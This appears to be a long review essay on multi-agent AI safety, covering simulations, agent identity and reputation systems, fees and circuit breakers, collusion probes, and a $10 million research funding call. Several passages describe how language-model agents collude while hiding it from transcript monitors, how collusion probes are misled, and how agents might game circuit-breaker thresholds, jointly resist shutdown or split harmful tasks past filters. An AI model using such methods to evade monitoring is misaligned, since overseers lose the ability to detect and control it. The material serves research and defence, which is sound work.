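E(N) = q(N) × Δ(N)

where q is the share of decisions that the mechanism reaches and Δ is how much it changes a decision when it does. Researchers can often calculate q from the program and measure Δ by asking a model for one decision at a time.

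Gossip can deter cheating in a small group but fail to in a large one. If a cheated agent warns four others, the warning reaches everyone in a group of five but almost nobody in a group of 5,000. In a simulation with fixed rules, the share of decisions that gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3% as the population grew a hundredfold, and the penalty for cheating almost vanished. Publishing the warnings kept the share near 93%. In a version with language models, gossip led to ten punishments among eight agents but affected none of 945 decisions among 64 agents. Anyone who had tested only the group of eight would have thought that gossip kept agents honest.

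Some of the predictions failed. Wu and Xiao expected that doubling either the number of agents warned or the life of a warning would double the largest population in which gossip still works. In their first test, doubling the two combined raised it by only about 19%, probably because agents with limited memories forgot old warnings as new ones arrived. The prediction held once they removed the memory limit and changed how they measured the failure point. Their successful predictions are more credible because they published this failure. They also correctly predicted 20 results from someone else's program, but that program involved no chance, so this mainly checked their arithmetic.

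A second requirement is to compare simulation results with logs from real deployments. For example, a booking site could give researchers its logs for March and ask them to predict how many tables agents will hold in April, and for how long. The simulation would have to predict this more accurately than a forecast that assumes April will be like March. In its call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences invites methods for using deployment data this way and asks for testbeds that make clear when their conclusions should be trusted. No published study appears to have made such a comparison for a large multi-principal system. Doing so would require each owner to hand over its part of the record, which many would regard as a trade secret.

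Results should also hold across models and environments. Ye and colleagues argue that a claim about language-model agents in general needs evidence from several frontier models. Even evidence from several models is weaker than it sounds, because different models often make the same mistakes. Changing the environment can reveal just as much, as it did in the restaurant example when the booking site granted holds at random instead of in order of arrival.

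The amount of checking a simulation needs depends on what the researchers want to claim. Ye and colleagues ask for little checking in a study that explores what might happen, more in one that explains why it happens, and the most in one that recommends a policy. They want researchers to decide beforehand which details to vary and what would count as the result holding up. Afterwards, the researchers should report whether the result held throughout, held only under certain conditions, depended on how they built the simulation, or remained unclear. This would take far fewer resources than testing everything, which no laboratory could do.

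### What a simulation can show without forecasting

Some simulations are useful even though they aren't meant to match reality. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a simulated city can become sharply segregated even if its residents have only mild preferences about their neighbours. Larooij and Törnberg call such models thought experiments in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of their review. They doubt that language models can serve this purpose, because a thought experiment has to be simple enough for researchers to see what caused its result.

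A single simulation can refute the claim that agents which pass every individual test will also be safe together, even if nobody understands why the group failed. The failure has to arise under conditions that could occur in a real deployment. The simulation doesn't show how often the failure would occur there, but it does show developers what to look for.

The absence of failure is much weaker evidence. If a simulation runs 12 times without a collapse, the true chance of a collapse could still be as high as 22% per run, because at that rate 12 runs would all avoid collapse about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a collapse, and they would cover only the conditions the researchers had thought to simulate.

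## Safeguards that act on the population

Some safeguards leave the agents unchanged and alter the conditions under which they interact. One example is agent infrastructure, the shared protocols and services through which agents identify themselves, communicate, pay and make commitments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to driving lessons, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

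The safeguards available for a population of agents depend on who governs the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts systems on this basis. A company can impose any rule on its own agents. On a shared marketplace, companies give up some of that control and accept common rules. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents, so protection depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

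### Identity and admission

The limit of one hold per diner in the restaurant example works only if the booking site can tell diners apart. Otherwise an agent could open three accounts and hold three tables. An agent ID is a unique identifier that an agent presents to whoever it deals with. A service can verify the identity of the person or company accountable for the agent, its principal, and link them to the agent, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. The link needn't be public, just as most people who see a car's number plate can't look up its owner. If IDs were linked to principals, a site could turn away agents that have no accountable principal, apply its limits to principals instead of accounts, and find out who was responsible for a harm.

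Agents are harder to track by ID than cars are by number plate, because agents can be copied, modified and merged. If an agent with a spotless record makes 1,000 copies that all use its ID, nobody can tell which copy caused a harm. If each copy gets a new ID, it starts without a record, and its owner can discard any ID that acquires a bad record. An owner can also replace the model behind an ID, which leaves a record of an agent that no longer exists. If two agents merge their memories, it is unclear whose record the result should inherit. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching an ID to each instance, such as a single chat session. That would distinguish the copies but not settle what record they should inherit. Schmidt Sciences lists updating and revoking the IDs of copied, modified or merged agents as an open problem.

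Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law needs two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an action to a human principal. Copying is a smaller problem here, because all 1,000 copies can be traced to the same owner, and thin identity is enough for the one-hold rule. "Thick" identity picks out an AI actor with stable goals, which the law could then reward or punish directly. To create thick identity, they propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It would need a digital certificate for every legal act. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share real power only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might squander the company's money. Nobody has tested this, and an owner might set up a new company for each risky job, as people do with shell companies.

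*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover specified powers, expire, and can't pass from one agent to another. The best-studied registry in use is much looser. It follows ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains that went live in January 2026. Each ID is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by 13 May. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file with a working service address.

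### Reputation

A reputation system turns reports of past conduct into a score that helps an agent decide whether to deal with a stranger. On ERC-8004, anybody except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, and the simplest score is the average. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. But the registry doesn't enforce a scale, so a single rating of 190 would also raise the average to 90.

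An owner needs only a new wallet to rate their own agent. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of raising an agent's average rating above 90 at $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without evidence that the reviewer had used the agent.

Between 59% and 91% of reviewers had wallets whose first funds traced back to a source shared with other reviewers. This suggests Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many reviewers. Without these reviewers, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings. A shared source of funds doesn't prove fraud, because a service that sets up wallets for honest customers could leave the same trace. However, the largest groups of reviewers with a shared source also gave many agents the same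 scores and labels.

One remedy is to count only evidence that costs money to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by the chains of past payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. False accounts that pay only each other have no such connection, but the drawback is that honest new sellers don't either. Using records of 66 million agent payments, worth $6.1 million in total, the researchers simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that compares buyers' purchases.

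*AgentValve* (2026) limits the damage a false reputation can do instead of trying to prevent false reputations. If Alice's agent extends $50 of trust to Bob's, everyone Bob's agent vouches for can together expose Alice to at most $50 in losses, however many identities Bob invents.

Even accurate records may not make agents cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which everybody gains if all cooperate but each player has an incentive not to. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved.

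| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with the partner's record and those of its past partners | 23% |
| New partners each round, with the partner's record only | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Longer records made the agents slightly less cooperative. The agents also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so they were not using reputation the way designers of reputation systems intend.

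### Commitments and limited authority

Contracts worked best because they changed what each agent stood to gain. In one of the games, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. If they agree beforehand that a player who defects must transfer 2 to a partner who cooperated, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

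Every contract in the experiment was binding. Strangers can make payments binding with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under set conditions. But the program can't check whether a hotel room was clean or a report was any good. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI judge could decide such questions, but they note that agents might manipulate the judge. They also propose that agents deposit a stake before taking on risky work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently.

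Commitments can make collusion easier too. Two sellers could sign a contract that requires whoever cuts prices first to compensate the other, which would remove the temptation to undercut. Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation among agents may harm outsiders, so a marketplace that offers contracts must also decide which ones to enforce.

Limiting each agent's authority protects the principal when an agent delegates. Suppose Alice lets her agent spend up to $200 on a hotel before Friday. The agent hires a search agent and gives it permission to look up prices but not to pay. An attacker who takes over the search agent can mislead Alice's agent but can't spend her money directly. If Alice cancels the permission, the cancellation has to reach every agent that received it and every site that accepts it. A site that checks for cancellations once a day could accept a cancelled permission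 for almost 24 hours, so it helps if permissions also have an expiry date.

### Fees, limits and circuit breakers

A fee can make an agent consider the trouble it causes others. In the restaurant example, 1,000 agents each tried to hold three of 1,200 tables. Suppose dinner is worth $20 to every user, a second table to choose from adds $3, and a third adds $1. An agent will hold an extra table only if the added choice is worth more than the fee.

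| Fee per extra table | Tables each agent holds | Users who get a table | Total value created |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 400 | $9,600 |
| $2 | 2 | 600 | $13,800 |
| $4 | 1 | 1,000 | $20,000 |

The total counts fees as money that moves from users to the site. When the fee is $4, nobody pays it, because no agent holds an extra table. A 50-cent fee would have changed nothing. A real site wouldn't know in advance how much its users value choice.

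The site could instead limit each account to one hold, but an agent would open a second account if that cost less than $3. A deposit avoids this problem because the site doesn't need to know who owns the accounts. If every hold requires a $4 deposit, which the site returns only for the table where the user eats, an agent that holds three tables through three accounts pays $12 and gets $4 back.

Tomašev and colleagues propose similar charges for agents that fill shared databases with repetitive text. They also propose small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage spam and slow runaway trading, but acknowledge that such taxes have downsides. An obvious one is that they also fall on harmless exchanges, including the very small trades that agents were supposed to make worthwhile.

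A circuit breaker halts or slows activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. The booking site could stop accepting holds once agents had taken 600 tables. The 200 users would then have to choose one table each, which would free 400 for others. Stock and futures exchanges already use such halts, such as the five-second halt in the 2010 flash crash. For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues want breakers that respond to signs such as a jump in transactions or one group seizing resources. These would start by raising fees for a few agents and, if necessary, end with a general pause.

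They expect capable agents to learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so they recommend keeping the triggers secret. But secrecy makes it harder for honest agents to avoid setting off the breaker, and for outsiders to check that the operator applies it fairly. An owner could also split activity among many agents that each stay within the limit, which brings back the problem of identity.

Separating agents from real systems limits how far a failure can spread. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents reach outside data only through approved gateways, and that people check consequential actions before they take effect. They concede that agents might act too fast for people to check. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own channel into each online service. If a self-copying instruction began to spread, the service could close that channel while people kept using the ordinary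 website. This works only if most agents use the channel, and agents that can operate ordinary websites may have little reason to use it unless it is faster.

Rules also need enforcement. Google DeepMind's 100 mathematicians had a written ban that nobody enforced. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two firms could collude by dividing the products between them. Without any rule, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions didn't reliably reduce it. When a program checked public market data for signs of collusion and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of 90 runs. In a real market, however, a regulator would have to decide what counts as a sign of collusion, and the firms would try to avoid showing it.

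### Detecting collusion

The highest published detection rates come from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. They tested the probes on a different task, in which agents playing blackjack passed each other hidden signals. For each model, the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor rates a random guilty case as more suspicious than a random innocent one (guessing would score 0.5). Claude Sonnet, given only the transcripts and some examples of collusion, caught 11 of 20 cases.

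The probes were less reliable when agents colluded without being instructed to. Reading transcripts may also help least in this situation, since agents in one such environment mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, explain why the near-perfect scores are misleading. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no innocent agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. Rose and colleagues' published probe couldn't distinguish these refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A second type of detector, which looks for unusual internal activity, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

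A probe trained on agents' own choices did better. After the researchers removed the instruction from the text, it still distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. Set to raise false alarms in 1% of innocent groups, it caught 45% of attempts before the final vote. The best monitor that read only the public discussion caught 5%, largely because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued openly for the outcome it wanted.

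Even when a probe has a false alarm rate of only 1%, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 groups are colluding. The better probe catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 innocent groups, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. If only 10 groups are colluding, about 4% of its alarms are correct. Such a monitor could help decide which groups to investigate, but its alarms alone would not justify punishing them.

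Probes are also unavailable where they would matter most. Ghanem's *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that no principal can look inside another's models, so a monitor of a shared marketplace has to rely on messages, actions and timing, and may not see all of those. Even complete records can produce misleading results. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical analysis of what OpenAI's agents wrote on the German wiki, reports that every unexplained zero in its results turned out to be a software bug. In a working monitor, such a zero could be mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong.

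### Tracing a harm to its source

After an agent causes harm, an investigator has to trace the chain of delegation back from that agent to whoever gave it the task, and so on to a principal. This requires IDs that persist through each hand-off and a log at every step. If a chain runs through five owners and each has a 90% chance of keeping a usable log, the investigator can trace the whole chain only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

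Tomašev and colleagues propose recording transactions and decisions in a shared log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. The log would not show whether an entry was true when it was written or whether the owner recorded everything. There appears to be no published success rate for tracing harms across several owners.

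### What is already in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. Parts of the infrastructure have since gone into use, but often in a weak form.

| Safeguard | In use | Proposed, or tested only in research |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Accounts on individual sites, ERC-8004 registration | IDs that bind every agent to a verified legal owner |
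| Reputation | ERC-8004 ratings | Ratings based on chains of payments |
| Commitments | Escrow, legal contracts, smart contracts | AI judges, stakes that careless agents lose |
| Limits and halts | Rate limits on websites, trading halts on exchanges | Circuit breakers and interaction taxes across an agent economy |
| Detection and tracing | Logs that each company keeps | Collusion probes, shared logs across owners |

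ERC-8004 also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, which would be harder to fake than ratings. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the registry by mid-May 2026.

### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* combines most of these measures in a four-layer proposal. Market design sets the rules of the environment, such as IDs, fees, stakes and circuit breakers. Baseline agent safety sets entry requirements for each agent, including resistance to malicious prompts and a reliable way to shut it down. Monitoring and oversight includes human inspectors, simulated attacks and checks for clusters of agents that might be turning into a patchwork AGI. Regulation includes legal liability, insurance, international agreements and limits on how much power any group of agents can accumulate.

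Tomašev and colleagues argue that the combination would be robust enough if the layers fail in largely unrelated ways. Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of dangerous events. If the misses are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1⁴). But if 1% of events get past all four for the same reason, while each layer still misses 10% overall, about one event in 100 gets through, a hundred times as many.

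The design creates several such reasons. Tomašev and colleagues call an agent's ID the anchor for its reputation, role and ownership. Someone who steals a trusted ID therefore gets past the entry rules, inherits a good score, misleads the monitors and directs legal liability at the wrong person. The monitors also rely on data that the market's own systems produce, so false records would affect both layers. If the AI judges and monitors run on the same models as the agents, they may share the agents' blind spots, and work by Kim and colleagues suggests that using different models would only partly solve this.

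One safeguard can also weaken another. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, much as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. If undoing mistakes is easy, developers and users have less reason to prevent them.

The failures are therefore unlikely to be independent, but the layers can still be worth having. In the example, four layers with a shared weakness let through a tenth as much as one layer alone. Designers can also reduce the overlap, for example by running monitors on different models from those the agents use, storing a second set of logs elsewhere, and choosing measures that don't depend on IDs, such as the restaurant deposit. Nobody has tested the four layers together, and Tomašev and colleagues describe many of the components as undeveloped.

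They add that regulating agents' visible interactions may be easier than aligning agents whose internal workings are opaque. This is persuasive for holds, payments and prices, which a marketplace can measure, but less so for collusion, because colluding agents rarely put their plans in writing.

### Privacy, central power and lock-in

An ID that follows an agent everywhere could reveal a lot about its user. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records would help attackers choose whom to target. They mainly propose limiting what the ID reveals. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only for a purpose such as legal action, or an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. Using an intermediary protects users from ordinary sites, but not from a careless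 or dishonest intermediary. Chan and colleagues also accept that binding agents to legal identities won't be appropriate everywhere. There is much less need for it when an agent only reads public web pages than when it borrows money.

Whoever runs the registry, the circuit breakers and the shared logs could use them to exclude a competitor or a critic. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, could capture these safeguards and use them against their purpose. They recommend several independent overseers and a balance between central and decentralised control. ERC-8004, which is decentralised, avoids the risk of a gatekeeper abusing their power, but it also has no one to stop a person from posing as a thousand reviewers.

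Early choices may also be hard to reverse, because agents need to use the same protocols as the agents they deal with. A company that controls a popular protocol can design it for its own benefit. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that a business funded by advertising might make it difficult for agents to block adverts from other agents. Other protocols will spread while developers wait for the needs to become clearer. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to test and strengthen the infrastructure that agents already use instead of trying to replace it, because safer alternatives would struggle to displace it.

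## The joint 10 million dollar funding call

On 11 June 2026, five organisations opened a call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. They offered up to $10 million in total for technical research on large populations of AI agents that many actors build and deploy. They aimed to support work on safeguards that no company has much reason to pay for, because those safeguards mainly protect other companies' customers. Most announcements gave the deadline as 8 August, but the Schmidt Sciences application portal showed the end of 9 August.

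In *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (Heaven, 2026), Shah said the funding was meant to start research outside technology companies, because academics can look further ahead than industry laboratories do. Shah thinks the main problem is that nobody has yet established multi-agent safety as a research field. Taken literally, this is too strong, since dozens of papers on the subject came out in 2026 alone. But most of them used their own simulations and measurements, which makes it hard for researchers to build on each other's results.

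### The partners and the papers behind the call

| Partner | What it is | Known part in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | A philanthropic organisation set up by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | Runs the call |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI research laboratory | Wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | A charity that supports research on making advanced AI better at cooperating | Produced *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* |
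| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | A British government agency that funds ambitious research | Wrote the *Scaling Trust* programme thesis |
| Google.org | Google's charitable arm | Supports the call |

The partners don't appear to have published how much each is paying. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists Google.org as a supporter and the others as joint organisers, which suggests that Google.org provides money without choosing projects. Who pays matters to applicants because one or more of the partners will fund each successful project, and Schmidt Sciences warns that these funders may attach their own conditions.

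The three works in the table each inspired the call with a different idea. Tomašev and colleagues contributed the idea of patchwork AGI, and Hammond and colleagues contributed the list of failures that tests of single agents miss. Hammond is the research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

ARIA's thesis, first published in 2025, is the most optimistic of the three. ARIA argues that agents need a way to make contracts with each other securely, in large numbers and without intermediaries, so that many independent owners can coordinate without handing power to one central platform. This is hard to reconcile with the proposals of Tomašev and colleagues, which rely on approved gateways, AI judges and somebody with the authority to halt the market. The funders haven't chosen between the two approaches. They invite research both on commitments that need no third party to enforce them and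 on circuit breakers, which need an operator.

### What the grants pay for

Tier 1 grants, of up to $300,000, are for exploratory research, pilot studies and narrow technical investigations. Tier 2 grants, from $300,000 to $1 million, are for more ambitious or collaborative projects. Projects in both tiers last one to two years. The $10 million would fund 10 projects at the Tier 2 maximum or 33 at the Tier 1 maximum.

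Projects funded by Schmidt Sciences can spend no more than 10% of the award on indirect costs, the share that a university keeps for buildings and administration. A $1 million grant therefore leaves at least $900,000 for research, or $450,000 a year over two years. At a hypothetical but typical $150,000 a year per researcher, that would pay for three researchers, with nothing left for computing. The largest Tier 1 grant would pay for one researcher for a little under two years.

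Teams have to pay for computing out of these grants. Schmidt Sciences notes that earlier grant holders spent some of their money on cloud computing, but the terms of the call mention no free computing time or model credits. According to Granted AI, another Schmidt Sciences call offers access to the organization's own computing resources and credits with the companies that sell frontier models. A similar offer would have made a large difference here, because one run of the million-agent simulation priced earlier at $200,000 would use up a fifth of the biggest grant. Under the same assumptions, a run with 1,000 agents costs $200, so comparing two versions with 12 runs of each costs $4,800. The grants are therefore better suited to simulating thousands of agents, although the funders ask how to ensure safety among millions.

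Universities, research institutes and other non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. A company could join a project but not lead it, and independent researchers needed a non-profit organisation to manage the money. Applicants did not need other funders to share the cost.

Schmidt Sciences normally pays one year at a time and decides on the next year after reviewing progress. A team with a two-year plan for a testbed would therefore need to show progress within about twelve months. Grant holders usually keep the intellectual property, but the funders welcome open tools. A testbed is of little use to the field if its builders don't share it, so reviewers have good reason to favour teams that promise to release theirs.

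### What the funders exclude

The funders ruled out ten kinds of work. The examples in the table are illustrations, not taken from the call.

| Out of scope | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of a single agent | A filter that stops an assistant from obeying injected instructions |
| Work that mainly makes agents more capable | A faster coordinator for a team of coding agents |
| Training agents to cooperate, with tests only on individuals or pairs | A model trained to share fairly with one partner |
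| Solutions that need one party in control of every agent | An auditor that reads all of a company's logs |
| AI that helps people cooperate | A mediator for disputes between neighbours |
| Unequal access to agents, and concentration of power | A better negotiating agent for people on low incomes |
| Work with no technical element | An essay on whether agents should have legal rights |
| Toy systems | A repeated prisoner's dilemma |
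| Standard mechanisms applied without adapting them | Star ratings designed for human sellers |
| Commercial products | A booking app |

Schmidt Sciences explains that some of the excluded topics have support elsewhere and that others concern single agents or fall outside the technical focus, so exclusion doesn't mean the funders consider a topic unimportant. The call excludes defences that protect one agent from prompt injection but covers studies of how an attack passes from agent to agent.

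The ban on toy systems has the widest consequences because it covers much of the existing research. The naming game, the shared-stock game of Willis and colleagues, and the arithmetic of the restaurant tables would qualify only if the applicants had a credible way to extend the results to agents with tools, lasting memory and realistic surroundings. Simple games make it much easier to see what caused a result, and the funders are giving up some of that clarity. But small changes in a simulation have often altered its outcome, so asking for a route from the game to a realistic setting seems reasonable.

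### Four research areas

The agenda has four areas: sandboxes and testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight and control. The funders expect work in the later areas to build on the earlier ones. For example, a regulator might want a tool that detects collusion between the pricing agents of rival petrol stations. The tool's designers would need a simulated market to test it in. They would also need to know which mixtures of sellers tend to keep prices high, and the tool would work better if each agent had an ID that linked it to its owner.

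The science of agent networks is the study of how the properties of individual agents produce the behaviour of the group. The funders want models that predict how collective abilities and instabilities change with the number of agents, their variety, their connections and their tools. They are particularly interested in phase transitions, where a small change abruptly affects the whole population, as when the R0 of an infection passes 1 and the infection can spread widely.

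This area also includes tests for dangerous abilities that a group has but its individual members lack. For instance, agents might jointly resist being shut down, or split a harmful task so that each part gets past a safety filter. The funders also want better definitions of collective agency. They say existing approaches, including work by Jørgensen and colleagues, either need an impractical number of observations and experiments or depend on simplified descriptions that are hard to construct for a real system.

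Infrastructure research is supposed to test and strengthen protocols already in use, such as A2A, which the funders think put usefulness ahead of security. Some topics involve things that software can do and people can't. For example, a buyer's agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that it can afford a hotel room while keeping its maximum price secret.

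Two agents could also make a binding promise without a court or an escrow service by handing their decisions to small programs that both can inspect. If each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither agent can gain by submitting one that cheats, because the other program would not cooperate with it. The method fails if an agent can swap its program after the inspection.

Oversight and control covers ways to detect, trace and stop harmful behaviour in deployed populations, including when a monitor sees only part of what the agents do. One topic is AI control, which means methods for limiting the damage a model can do even if it is trying to get around its overseers. The funders want researchers to test these methods against groups of agents that work together to defeat them. Another topic is information design, the choice of what to reveal to which agents. For example,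 showing how many tables are left on a booking site might lead agents to hold fewer, or it might start a rush to book.

However, all four areas are in the same funding round, so a team that begins work on a collusion detector in early 2027 won't have a testbed from another team in this round ready to use. The funders encourage teams in different areas to collaborate and invited applicants to say what testbeds they would need. That should help if the teams building testbeds release early versions before their grants end.

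### Why the funders call testbeds the bottleneck

Schmidt Sciences argues that without realistic and reproducible environments, researchers can't easily evaluate or compare progress in the other three areas. Research on collusion probes shows the problem. Rose and colleagues reported near-perfect scores, which proved misleading once Mohsin and Rahman added agents that refused to collude. A common testbed that included such agents would have revealed the weakness at once and let researchers compare every later detector on the same cases.

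The argument is convincing for detectors, reputation systems and protocols, because their value depends on how well they work in a population. It is less convincing for theory, since Jørgensen and colleagues developed a definition of collective agency and tried it on simulated voters without using a large population of language-model agents.

Mistakes in a popular testbed, such as a simulated marketplace, can also affect a whole field if every team adjusts its methods to that testbed. Using several testbeds would reduce this risk, particularly if a detector built for one could run in the others. The funders therefore invite work on common infrastructure that connects testbeds or records information across many agents.

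### Five criteria for a testbed

Google DeepMind says possible environments include virtual marketplaces, simulated ecosystems and workflows that cross several organisations. The funders want any environment to be scalable, high-fidelity, externally valid, safe and secure, and reproducible. A team could, for example, propose a simulated booking market in which agents with different owners reserve restaurant tables and hotel rooms.

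To be scalable, the market must support a realistic number of agents with suitably varied tools and sources of knowledge. A testbed limited to 100 agents would have missed the shortage of restaurant tables. The agents must also vary because identical copies would reveal little about a market where owners configure their agents differently.

High fidelity means the testbed captures what frontier agents do. A program that always holds three restaurant tables would be a coarse abstraction, because a frontier agent might instead swap reservations with another agent, open a second account or call the restaurant. The funders want agents to interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and means of communication. This makes each agent more expensive, which conflicts with scalability. The funders recognise the conflict and would also support research on smaller models that imitate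 frontier agents accurately enough to replace some of them.

External validity is probably the hardest requirement. The team must explain under which conditions its conclusions can be trusted, though the simulation need not copy the real world in every respect. For example, the team might find that its estimates of shortages hold for sites where reservations are free and last several hours, but not for sites that charge a deposit. To support that claim, it would need to compare the simulation with records from both kinds of site. The funders invite better methods for using such records, but they can't force a booking company to share them. At least in this area, access to data may limit research more than the lack of a testbed does.

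A safe and secure testbed lets researchers provoke dangerous behaviour while keeping it contained. Containment is difficult even for OpenAI, which had intended to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face and has far greater resources than a university team with a $1 million grant. The simplest precaution is to cut the agents off from the internet and give them copies of the websites they need. But the copies will gradually go out of date, and agents that notice something odd may suspect a test and change their behaviour, which makes the simulation less realistic.

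If an experiment is reproducible, other researchers can repeat it and compare methods under the same conditions. Fixing the tasks and random seeds is not enough, because a company can change or withdraw the model behind an agent. Wu and Xiao's agents, for example, changed behaviour within days under the same model name. Researchers can store an openly available model and rerun it years later, but it may not behave like the frontier agents they want to study. The booking team could run both, using the stored model as a fixed reference and the frontier models for up-to-date results.

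### What an applicant would have to deliver

Applicants set their own milestones and deliverables, and reviewers judge whether these are ambitious, well defined and achievable in the time available. Reviewers also consider the proposal's scientific quality, the team's skills, the budget and the likely effect on the field. They assess "philanthropic fit" by asking whether some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Microsoft has already built a simulated marketplace, so a team proposing another would need to explain what theirs would add, such as persistent agents with different owners or a comparison with real transactions.

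The funders expect a testbed to support comparisons between theories, protocols and oversight methods from the other three areas. For the booking market, other teams would therefore need software they can run, a fixed set of tasks and measurements, and a way to insert their own reputation system or collusion detector. They would also need logs that follow an interaction from one agent to the next, baseline results without any safeguard, and a statement of where the conclusions apply.

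The funders would also consider a proposal that takes on just one part of this without building a new testbed, such as a method for checking a simulation against deployment data or a logging system that works in many environments. They prefer depth to breadth, so a thorough solution to one such problem is better than a thin attempt at all five criteria.

### The awards

The partners planned to announce the successful projects in autumn 2026. No public list of awards appears to exist as of early December, so the share of the money that will go to testbeds is unknown. The funders may also spend less than the $10 million upper limit.

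Successful foreign applicants may have to wait for their money, because Schmidt Sciences must establish that their institution is equivalent to an American charity, and a new check can take up to 90 days. A team chosen at the end of November might therefore receive nothing until the end of February 2027, and a one-year project would then finish in early 2028. In June 2026, Shah told Heaven that it would be a few more months before there were enough agents throughout the economy for the risks to become a real concern. If that forecast is right, agents will be interacting on a large scale before most of these testbeds are finished.

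## Other funders and the dispute over where the money should go

ARIA, one of the five partners in the joint call, is spending far more on its own programme, Scaling Trust. The programme has a budget of £49.8 million (about $65 million at $1.30 to the pound) and aims to build tools that let agents deal safely with strangers' agents. The other funding sources are either much smaller or mainly support AI safety in general.

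### ARIA's Scaling Trust

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides the programme into three tracks. One funds open-source tools, another funds theory, and the third funds the Arena, a competition in which agents carry out tasks while other agents attack them. ARIA argues that tools are unlikely to be secure if nobody has attacked them, and that testing without theory is guesswork.

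The tools are supposed to cover a whole transaction. Suppose Alice's agent is bargaining with a hotel's agent and must not reveal the most she would pay. One tool would turn her loose wishes into a precise security policy, and another would negotiate rules that both agents accept. A third would design a protocol, the exact sequence of messages and cryptographic checks that enforces those rules. Afterwards, a fourth would examine the record and give Alice a short statement showing that the hotel's agent had followed the rules.

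The first grants, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, include awards to seven tooling projects and two theory teams. Samuele Marro of the Institute for Decentralized AI leads Dovetail, which automates the design of protocols. In an earlier project for ARIA, described in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro and colleagues worked on contracts between language-model agents that don't trust each other. This line of work is promising because contracts also produced the most cooperation in the games that Tewolde and colleagues ran. Amanda Prorok's team at the University of Cambridge embeds watermarks in the movements of robots to certify how they behave. One of the theory teams studies "self-proving" models, which learn to supply a checkable proof with each answer.

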